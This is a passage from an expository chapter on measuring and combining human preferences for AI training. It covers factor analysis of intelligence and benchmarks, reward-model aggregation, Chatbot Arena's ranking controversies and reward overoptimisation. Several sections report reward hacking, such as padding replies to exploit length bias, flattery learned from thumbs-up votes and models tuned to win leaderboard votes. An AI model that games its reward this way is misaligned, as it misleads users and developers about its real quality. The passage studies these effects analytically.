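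The perspectivists' strongest argument is for keeping every annotator's answers, with an anonymous identifier for each person. This takes little effort and makes most of the methods in this section possible. HelpSteer2 originally left out the examples with the most disagreement, and researchers could study them only because the individual ratings had been kept.

Whether to train on the disagreement is a separate decision. It depends partly on which of Coyne's roles the annotators are playing and partly on whether the disagreement is real. In the two-group example, most of the disagreement would disappear if the developer asked which reply people would rather receive. The choices of the 20% who still picked the brisk reply would be much more likely to reflect a real difference in taste.

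## Combining answers without a theory of what is combined

Even if every disagreement between annotators reflected a real difference in taste, a developer training one reward model would still have to turn many answers into one score. *Theory-free aggregation* means doing this with a statistical procedure but no theory of what the score measures.

Developers combine items when, for example, they average a reply's marks for clarity, accuracy and warmth into one mark for quality. This assumes that the three have something in common. Developers also combine people, such as by pooling the choices of a thousand annotators into one preference, which requires a rule about whose wishes count and by how much. Psychologists have argued about combining items for over a century, mostly in intelligence tests.

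### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that each mark depends on a general ability that affects every subject, later called *g*, and on a specific ability that affects only one. The correlation between two subjects then depends only on how strongly each draws on *g*:

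*r*₁₂ = *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

Here *λ* is a subject's *loading*, its correlation with *g*. Suppose pupils' marks have these correlations:

| | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| English | | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Maths | | | 0.35 |

A researcher can work backwards from the table to the loadings. For classics, the squared loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for English, 0.7 for maths and 0.5 for telling musical pitches apart. These four numbers reproduce all six correlations. The columns are also in a constant ratio. For example, classics correlates 1.125 times as strongly as English with both maths and pitch. Spearman took this pattern as evidence of a general factor.

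The pattern later did not hold in larger sets of tests, so psychologists added smaller factors for abilities such as verbal and spatial reasoning but kept *g* as the largest. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence test scores.

### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, produced Spearman's pattern with dice. Each die stood for an ability, and an imaginary boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to it. If one test used 20 dice, another used 21, and they shared five, their correlation would be 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson assigned 145 dice to ten tests, and there was no general factor because no die counted towards more than five of the tests.

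Thomson and his students threw the dice 5,220 times for 36 imaginary boys. On Spearman's criterion, where a perfect pattern scores 1, the results averaged 1.04 (the correction for sampling error can push the figure above 1). Thomson had shown that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping abilities, but he wrote that the existence of general ability remained an open question.

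Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson later let chance arrange them, which makes the argument simpler:

1. Suppose the mind has 1,000 unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 500.
2. Any two tests will share about 250.
3. Their correlation will be about 250/√(500 × 500) = 0.5.
4. Every pair of tests has about the same correlation, so one factor with a loading of 0.71 on each test accounts for the whole table.

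That factor explains half the variance in each test, much as *g* does. Yet with ten tests, on average only about one of the 1,000 abilities contributes to all ten.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated a similar model with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. One factor described 48% of the variance among 1,000 imaginary people, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. Across a thousand repeats with new overlaps, the average was 29%. Shalizi notes that the model fits one factor too well, since data from real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that the simulated data passed.

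Tredoux (2025) objects in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without, because any ability in the pool can help with any test and so is already a small piece of general ability. This seems partly right, since a person's total across the pool would behave like *g* and correlate 0.71 with every test. But the total is a sum of the abilities and doesn't cause them. If *g* is instead a single cause, improving it should raise every score, whereas training one of Thomson's 1,000 abilities would slightly raise only about half the scores.

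### Abilities that help each other grow

Correlations can also arise if abilities start out unrelated and then support each other. A child with a large vocabulary finds some problems easier to reason about, and reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues call this the mutualism model in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017). Each ability grows towards its own limit, which depends on genes and surroundings, and the other abilities help it grow further.

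With only two abilities, growth stops when

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *cx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *cx*₁

where *x* is the final level of an ability, *K* is its own limit and *c* is the strength of the help. If the two limits are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the final levels is 2*c*/(1 + *c*²). A modest *c* of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.47.

Van der Maas and colleagues report that when all abilities help each other equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. One round of test scores therefore can't show which model is right. Researchers have begun to follow children over time instead. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren on three occasions and concluded that associative learning and abstract reasoning reinforced each other. A reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning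 and fluid intelligence*, disputes that conclusion.

### What prediction can show

Defenders of *g* can reply that it predicts things people care about. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) combined 630 samples of workers and trainees. General ability predicted all five outcomes, which included supervisors' ratings, production records and grades. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* puts the current estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.24, or 0.31 after statistical corrections. The size of those corrections is disputed. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* notes that the most widely cited figures rest mainly on studies from before the 1970s, and a later set of 264 studies found distinctly weaker relationships.

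Even a correlation of 0.24 can help an employer choose among many applicants, but it doesn't show what *g* is. If jobs draw on the same pool of abilities as the tests, Thomson's total would predict job performance too. Shalizi suggests that adding physical fitness and good looks to an IQ score would probably improve its predictions of success in life, but nobody would think the sum measured a single cause.

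Another argument for *g* is that different sets of tests yield nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95. This makes it unlikely that *g* is an accident of one test designer's choices. But it doesn't rule out Thomson's explanation, because in his model the total scores from two separate sets of ten tests would correlate at 0.91 if there were no measurement error.

### General factors in AI benchmarks

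AI researchers have recently found general factors of their own, by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

| Source | Models | What they were tested on | Variance the largest factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* (2026) | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
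| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

These figures are higher than those for people, but Krakauer points out that companies build each model to improve on earlier ones, so old models do badly at everything and new ones do well. That alone produces strong correlations. Among the four models in Krakauer's sample from September 2024 onwards, the largest factor explained 64% of the variance on four benchmarks. This might mean that newer models are becoming more specialised, but four models are far too few to show it.

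The number of factors is also uncertain. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but kept three because the second and third were larger than chance would produce. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue, the old objection to *g* applies here too, because factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out other explanations.

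A general factor might mostly reflect size. When Shalizi ran a factor analysis on features of cars, such as weight, length and horsepower, the main factor was roughly how big the car was. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tested whether the general factor in language models is similar, using 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks, including spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. This factor was related to a model's number of parameters, the usual measure of size (*R*² = 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

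Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences several capabilities, and each capability raises scores along an S-shaped curve. Three factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%, replaced the dominant factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor was best explained as a proxy for size.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the general factor. Size does matter, but removing its estimated effect only reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The full model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that whether one factor dominates can depend on how the scores are transformed.

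Reply length could produce a general factor in preference data, as model size may in benchmarks. If annotators give longer replies higher marks for clarity, accuracy and warmth, the three marks will correlate, and a developer who averages them will partly be measuring length. Comparing replies of equal length would show how much of the general factor remains.

### The average airman

Combining measurements from different people raises a different problem, even when everyone agrees on what the measurements mean. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels, an Air Force lieutenant, looked for average men among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. On most measurements, this range included the middle 25–30% of men. He then went through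 the measurements one at a time, removing everyone who was not average on that measurement.

| Measurement | Men still average | Expected if the measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 12 | 2 |
| Neck | 6 | 1 |
| Waist | 3 | 0 |
| Thigh | 2 | 0 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0 |

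The last column is calculated by multiplying the shares of men who were average on each measurement, as if the measurements were independent. Big men tend to be big all over, so more men remained after the early steps than this calculation predicts. Bodies have something like a general factor of size, but it was too weak for any of the men to be average on all ten measurements.

The result partly reflects how narrowly Daniels defined "average", and some men would have passed if he had used a wider range. *A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* recently repeated the test on two modern databases and found a few people who passed all ten steps. In a combined military sample of men and women, the three who passed were all men, because the pooled average suited women even less well.

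Daniels advised engineers to design for a range of bodies. A doorway as high as the average man would make about half of all men stoop, but one high enough for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of Air Force men walk through upright. In the usual account, which the writer Todd Rose popularised, the Air Force then told manufacturers to make cockpits fit nearly all pilots, and the manufacturers responded with adjustable seats, pedals and helmet straps. Daniels's study probably didn't start the use of adjustable parts, since some wartime fighters already had adjustable seats and pedals.

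### When the majority's favourite loses

An average body is easy to define, though it may fit nobody. But there are several reasonable ways to combine people's preferences, and they can produce different winners.

Suppose annotators again compare the warm reply (A), the brisk one (B) and the list of breathing exercises (C). This time nobody makes mistakes, and there are two groups:

- 60% rank them A, B, C;
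- 40% rank them B, C, A.

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, 60% prefer A to C, and more than 80% prefer B to C. If a developer collects equal numbers of votes on each pair and fits the Bradley–Terry model used in reward models, B gets the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others.

| Pair | Actual share for the first reply | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
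| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model assigns each reply a single score, and the best compromise is about 1.5 for B, 1.2 for A and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C every time, whereas A loses to both B and C in the smaller group. A language model that always gave the highest-scoring reply would therefore be brisk with everyone.

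B could be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Voting theorists have disagreed about such cases since the eighteenth century. A developer who wants to avoid replies that many people dislike has a good reason to choose B.

However, the result also depends on which pairs people judged. A would win without C, or if the developer collected more than twice as many votes on A against B as on each of the other pairs. A company could therefore unintentionally change its chatbot's manner by changing how it samples replies.

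### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that the example follows from a general rule. They define *hidden context* as anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example, it is the annotator's group. It could also be the instructions annotators were following, or a mood that made them careless.

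They prove that, with unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies by their *Borda count*. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. In the example:

- A scores (60% + 60%)/2 = 60%;
- B scores (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%;
- C scores (40% + 0%)/2 = 20%.

The rule does not directly account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% each gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of the votes go against it, so the reward model learns to leave it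 out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to recover the ranking by average benefit, so a better algorithm can't fully solve this using the same data. Ordinary training does recover that ranking if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. That may be a fair assumption when the only hidden context is carelessness, but it fails for the grant. They also see the opposite risk, that a system that gave full weight to strong feelings could end up serving a small group with extreme wishes.

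Borda counting also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win. This risk seems minor with paid annotators, who rarely care how the model turns out, but larger if a company trains on public votes about contested subjects.

### Scores with a spread

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is a *distributional* reward model, which estimates a range of possible scores for each reply. In one version, the model gives each reply an average *μ* and a spread *σ*, and predicts that A beats B with probability

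Φ[(*μ*ᴀ − *μ*ʙ) / √(*σ*ᴀ² + *σ*ʙ²)]

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. This is Thurstone's law of 1927 with the correlation between impressions set to zero. Unlike Thurstone's Case V, it lets people disagree more about some replies than others.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its data doesn't show which question each annotator was answering. The replies explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected the mixture without that information.

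The next test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about which ordinary reply was more helpful. The distributional version assigns a probability to each of several possible scores for a reply.

| Reward model and labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
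|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious version, which scores each reply by the bottom 1% of its range and so marks down replies that do very badly by one standard. Estimating a spread did not help by itself. The cautious version suits safety, where a serious failure matters more than a slightly better answer. For matters of taste, it would favour replies that nobody strongly dislikes, and the nervous speaker would probably get the brisk reply. The test covered only how reward models scored existing answers, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the cautious scores would behave.

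### Fitting the reply to the person

A distributional reward model, like Daniels's table of body sizes, describes how people vary. It can show that people disagree about warm replies, but not which reply a particular user wants. For that, a developer needs a *personalised* reward model, which is closer to an adjustable seat because it estimates separate scores for each person or group.

Recent results suggest that adapting a chatbot to each user requires information from that user. If demographic details barely help to predict a new person's ratings, as Orlikowski and colleagues found, a chatbot can't adapt to a user by looking up their demographic group. PEBS, from 2026, also needs judgements from each annotator it calibrates. The replies people compare must also differ, as they do in the Community Alignment dataset, or people can't express different tastes.

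A rough calculation shows what it would cost to measure each person's tastes. In the 2026 study of replies that draw on personal information, people repeated their choice 68% of the time, as they would if they picked the reply they really preferred 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). At that rate, the majority of five comparisons would correctly identify whether someone prefers warmth or briskness about 94% of the time. Measuring ten unrelated tastes, as many as Daniels's measurements, would take 50 comparisons per person. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgement, that would cost at least $50 per person, or $50 million for a million users.

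Developers could reduce this by learning from users with similar tastes or by relying on unpaid ratings. But people whose answers are unstable would still be hard to model, as Keswani and colleagues found. Unpaid ratings also have their own bias. OpenAI found that thumbs-up votes probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. A model tuned to one person's approval could flatter that person even more effectively.

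Personalisation is also wrong for some questions. Pilots can adjust their seats, but the altimeter should read the same for everyone. A chatbot can vary its tone with the user, but it should give the same warning about mixing cleaning products even to users who dislike warnings. When everyone must get the same reply, the developer still needs a rule for combining preferences, and should choose it before collecting the votes.

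The chatbot can adjust to the nervous speaker more simply by asking whether they would like reassurance or a practice plan. This adds a step to the conversation, and some people won't know what they want, but it needs no history of past choices and lets the speaker change their mind the next day.

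## Preference leaderboards as tests with consequences

Unlike an airman, who can't lengthen his arms for a measurement, schools and AI companies can adapt to the tests used to judge them. A test may then stop measuring what it measured before.

### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, argued in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was school tests, which he thought were informative under ordinary teaching but misleading once teachers aimed for high scores. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the similar claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

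In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues described an unnamed American school district where officials had pressed schools to raise their scores on a commercial test. When the district switched to a different test in 1987, the average maths score of its third-grade pupils fell by about half a school year. By 1990, scores on the new test had returned to roughly the old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a year lower than pupils had in the last year the district used it.

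If children had been learning more maths, they should have done better on both tests. Most of the recovery therefore seems to have been specific to the test in use. Koretz calls this score inflation. Teachers can produce it without cheating, by spending more time on the topics and question formats they know come up each year.

### Do consequences bear on validity?

Messick argued in his 1989 chapter that validity covers both how people interpret a score and how they act on it. If a reading test leads teachers to drop novels and drill short passages, anyone judging the test should take that into account. But he held that a bad consequence counts against a test's validity only if it comes from a fault in the test, such as covering too little of the construct. If a sound test shows that a school teaches badly and officials close the school, the closure may be harsh, but it doesn't make the test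 less valid.

James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, objected in 1997 that treating consequences as part of validity confuses the accuracy of a test's results with how people use them. He agreed that test makers should study consequences, but thought they should do so under another name. A thermometer can correctly show a fever even if the doctor then prescribes the wrong drug. The definition of validity that Borsboom and colleagues proposed also leaves consequences out.

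Popham seems right about any single reading. The comparison with a thermometer breaks down over time, though, because a person's temperature doesn't change in response to being measured. In Koretz's district, using the scores changed what a given score meant, so evidence of validity from earlier years no longer applied. Even someone who defines validity purely as truth has to check it again once people start trying to raise the score. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a related feedback loop in machine learning, where a popular benchmark and a particular type of model reinforce each other.

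### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then Arena. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes and reports the results on a scale borrowed from chess, where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᴀ − *R*ʙ)/400))

and *R* is a model's rating. A lead of 10 points means that a model should win about 51% of votes against its rival, a lead of 100 points 64%, and a lead of 400 points 91%. Two models need never meet, because the calculation links them through shared opponents.

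As with reward models, the mix of comparisons can affect a leaderboard's results. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 the company has given less weight to votes on pairs that appear often. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties in the ranking.

In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The voters are volunteers, and Arena's rules don't name a population they should represent. By Meng's formula, even a huge number of votes gives little protection against bias if people with particular tastes are more likely to vote. Voters also judge replies to their own prompts, and the evidence that people reward flattery is strongest in that situation.

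Arena does look for some other biases. It discards votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns, and votes on conversations in which someone tried to make a model reveal its name. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to, so it added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model.

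### The correction for length and formatting

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the leaderboard, asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. The group added differences in style to the model:

log odds that A wins = *r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ + *γ* × (difference in style)

Here *r* is a model's strength and *γ* measures how much a feature, such as length or the number of headings, helps a reply to win. If two models win equally often but one writes much longer replies, and longer replies generally win, the corrected ranking puts the briefer model ahead. GPT-4o mini fell and Claude rose, and length had the largest effect of the features. The operators later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

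The correction can't fully separate style from substance. Suppose the longer reply to the nervous speaker wins because it includes a useful breathing exercise. The correction will attribute some of the exercise's effect to length. A developer can also respond to the correction by changing a feature it doesn't measure, such as how confident a reply sounds. The uncorrected ranking is best read as showing which model voters like as it is, and the corrected ranking as estimating which they might like if the models wrote in a similar style.

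### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers reported that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had 10. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

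Choosing the best of several scores can raise a rating through luck alone. For example, a company could enter 27 identical copies of a model, collect 1,000 votes for each against evenly matched opponents, and keep only the highest score.

1. Random error in each rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points.
2. The highest of 27 random draws is typically about 2 standard deviations above the average.
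3. The company can therefore expect its best copy to score about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its summary of the findings gives about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

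Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that any company could test private versions if Arena had room.

Arena seems right about luck. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is smaller than the margin on either score, and the rough calculation above gives a gain of about 14 points for 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's figure. But companies normally test versions that differ, so choosing the top scorer also selects for the style voters like most, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is fair if the company wants to please Arena's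 voters, but by Campbell's law, the same version may not be best for everything else.

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on the leaderboard in April 2025. The version that Meta released ranked 32nd when it was added. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference".

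Singh and colleagues also argued that large companies receive more data to practise on. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. To measure the benefit, they trained otherwise similar models on different mixtures of data. Increasing Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefit on other tasks.

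Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure describes existing models, and training on Arena's data could weaken the relationship. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data raises scores on similar prompts, much as practice did in Koretz's district, but weaker evidence about how people would have voted.

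### Arena's rules and standing in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the October 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena still gives private results only to the company |
| Limit the number of private versions | No fixed limit, only Arena's capacity |
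| Retire the same share of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show voters the pairs whose ranking is least certain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also added its own protections. In its 2025 reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, until the released model received another 2,000 votes. The rule it adopted that September puts a "preliminary" label on every model that companies have tested anonymously, until the model has enough fresh votes. This covers more models than the promise did, but the rule sets no specific number of votes. A company that wants a score at launch, before its model is generally available, must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules deal with luck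 and with substitutions like Meta's, but a company can still tune a model to voters' tastes and then release it.

The leaderboard has meanwhile become a large business. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI developers buy Arena's paid evaluations, so Arena ranks some of its own customers. This doesn't show that the rankings favour them, and outsiders can partly check the rankings because Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data.

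Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes. One of its scores, "steerability", at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned nothing. The score was an example of the naming fallacy Brigham described. Arena corrected it in September and explained the fault publicly, then fixed a similar one in October.

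### A review of 445 benchmark articles

Arena is better documented than many AI benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, mostly published between 2020 and 2024.

| Finding | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
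| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the articles that gave a definition, 47.8% defined something whose meaning experts dispute. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, for example with "harmlessness". At least 27% of the benchmarks included items their designers chose because they were easy to obtain, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

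The count for construct validity is generous because it includes designers who only suggested that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. Agreement between two reviewers who read the same 46 articles averaged a kappa of 0.52, so small differences between the figures mean little. Only 13% of the benchmarks used human ratings for any of their scoring, so the review is better evidence about AI benchmarks generally than about preference benchmarks. The figure of 16% is still striking because designers can report a margin of error without a theory of what their benchmark measures.

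### Do reward-model benchmarks predict what training produces?

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) scores a reward model by the share of pairs in which it picks the reply known to be better. But developers want to know whether training with that reward model will produce a good chatbot.

Evan Frick and colleagues, several of whom worked on Arena, tested this link in 2024. They used nine reward models to train nine versions of one language model, then collected about 12,000 human votes on the results. The reward models' accuracy on a large set of human preferences predicted the votes fairly well, and much better than their RewardBench scores did. Nine models are too few to settle the matter, and the better predictor resembled the final test because both relied on Arena's voters.

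Accuracy predicts training results weakly partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. In 2025 Noam Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be poor for training a language model. If it gives the language model's typical replies nearly identical scores, training improves the language model very slowly. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores more widely can produce better results in the same training time.

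RewardBench 2, released in 2025, better predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of several finished replies. It also found that a high score was not enough for reinforcement learning, where results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. A developer can therefore use these benchmarks to rule out bad reward models, but has to train a language model with a promising one and test the result to find out whether it works.

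### When training targets the measure

Accuracy can also hide an error that matters only after training. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to a reply's score for every extra 100 words, whether or not they help. If the replies in the test set are all between 150 and 250 words long, length shifts the difference between two scores by at most 0.1. That changes an even chance of winning to 52.5%, which hardly anyone would notice.

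During training, the language model can pad a reply to 2,000 words. The reward model scores that reply 1.8 points above an equally good 200-word reply and gives it an 86% chance of winning. The error per word hasn't changed, but training has moved the replies to lengths where the total error is largest.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this process in 2022. Because human labels are expensive, they let one large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then selected or trained for replies that the smaller models scored highly. When they generated *n* replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the true score (that of the large model) approximately followed

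true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary replies, and *α* and *β* are constants estimated from the data. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the true score rises to 1 when the developer keeps the best of about 150 replies. It falls to 0.75 with the best of about 22,000, although the smaller model's score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline.

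These experiments had no human judges, but a 2020 OpenAI study of summarising found the same pattern with people. Moderate training produced summaries that people preferred, but heavier training produced ones they liked less, even though the reward model predicted the opposite.

The schools in Koretz's study also worked to raise a measured score, but slowly, because teachers saw the results once a year and had to guess which lessons had raised them. In RLHF, the algorithm can score a vast number of replies and learn from each, which makes small systematic errors more dangerous in a reward model than in most of the older tests. Developers can slow the process by penalising the model for moving too far from the original, or they can collect new judgements on the trained model's replies, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week.

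### Secret items, parallel forms and margins of error

Testing organisations keep future questions secret so that nobody can memorise the answers. Arena gets some of this protection from its users, who constantly write new prompts. But people often ask the same things. When Arena limited the most repeated prompts in July 2025, it removed about 10% of votes. Companies also receive the prompts Arena sends to their models, and under its rules Arena shares conversations from private tests with them to help them improve their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the format and subjects popular on the site, a problem that new prompts of the same kind would not reveal.

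A *parallel form* is a second test that covers the same material with different questions. AI researchers have occasionally used parallel forms. In 2024 a team at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, while the leading models scored about the same on both. RewardBench 2 also has new prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. But its designers also made the test harder, with four replies to choose from where the first version usually had two, so the drop doesn't measure score inflation.

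Arena has adopted the reporting of uncertainty more fully than other practices from human testing, and it publishes a confidence interval with each rating. The interval covers only random error in the votes, not the effects of who votes or of tuning a model to please those voters.

A close equivalent of Koretz's check would be a second panel whose judgements no company can train on. Its members could use each chatbot for real problems and later report how things went. If a new model rose on Arena but helped nervous speakers no more than its predecessor did, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to win votes.

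## Professional standards, disclosure and law as safeguards

A developer has little commercial reason to pay for a second panel that might show its new model is no better than the old one. Test publishers and pollsters rarely volunteered for such checks either. They adopted many of them under pressure from professional associations and courts, or after embarrassing public failures.

### The testing Standards

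*Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025) traces the testing profession's rules to the 1950s. The American Psychological Association published recommendations for psychological tests in 1954, and two educational associations published theirs for achievement tests a year later. Since 1966, the three groups have jointly written the rules, now called the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 1966 edition had 148 standards in 40 pages, and the current edition, from 2014, has 240 in 230 pages.

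The 1954 recommendations already included construct validity, although Zahner and colleagues say it first appeared in the 1974 edition. Cronbach chaired the committee that wrote the 1954 recommendations, Meehl was a member, and the two explained the idea at length in their 1955 paper.

Under the 2014 edition of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, a publisher should say what a score means and what people may use it for, then give evidence for each use. The evidence can come from the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how the questions relate to one another, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of testing. The publisher should also report the reliability of every score it publishes and examine whether the test is fair to different groups, for instance by looking for differential item functioning. A developer who followed these rules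 would need evidence that a "helpful" score is a good basis for training a model, and separate evidence that it is a good basis for ranking finished models.

The associations cannot force a publisher to comply, but courts and regulators cite the Standards. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) introduced the committee that is now revising them. When one of the associations asked its members what to change, 24 comments were about AI and automation, but only 69 of about 1,700 members (4%) gave usable answers.

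### Griggs v. Duke Power

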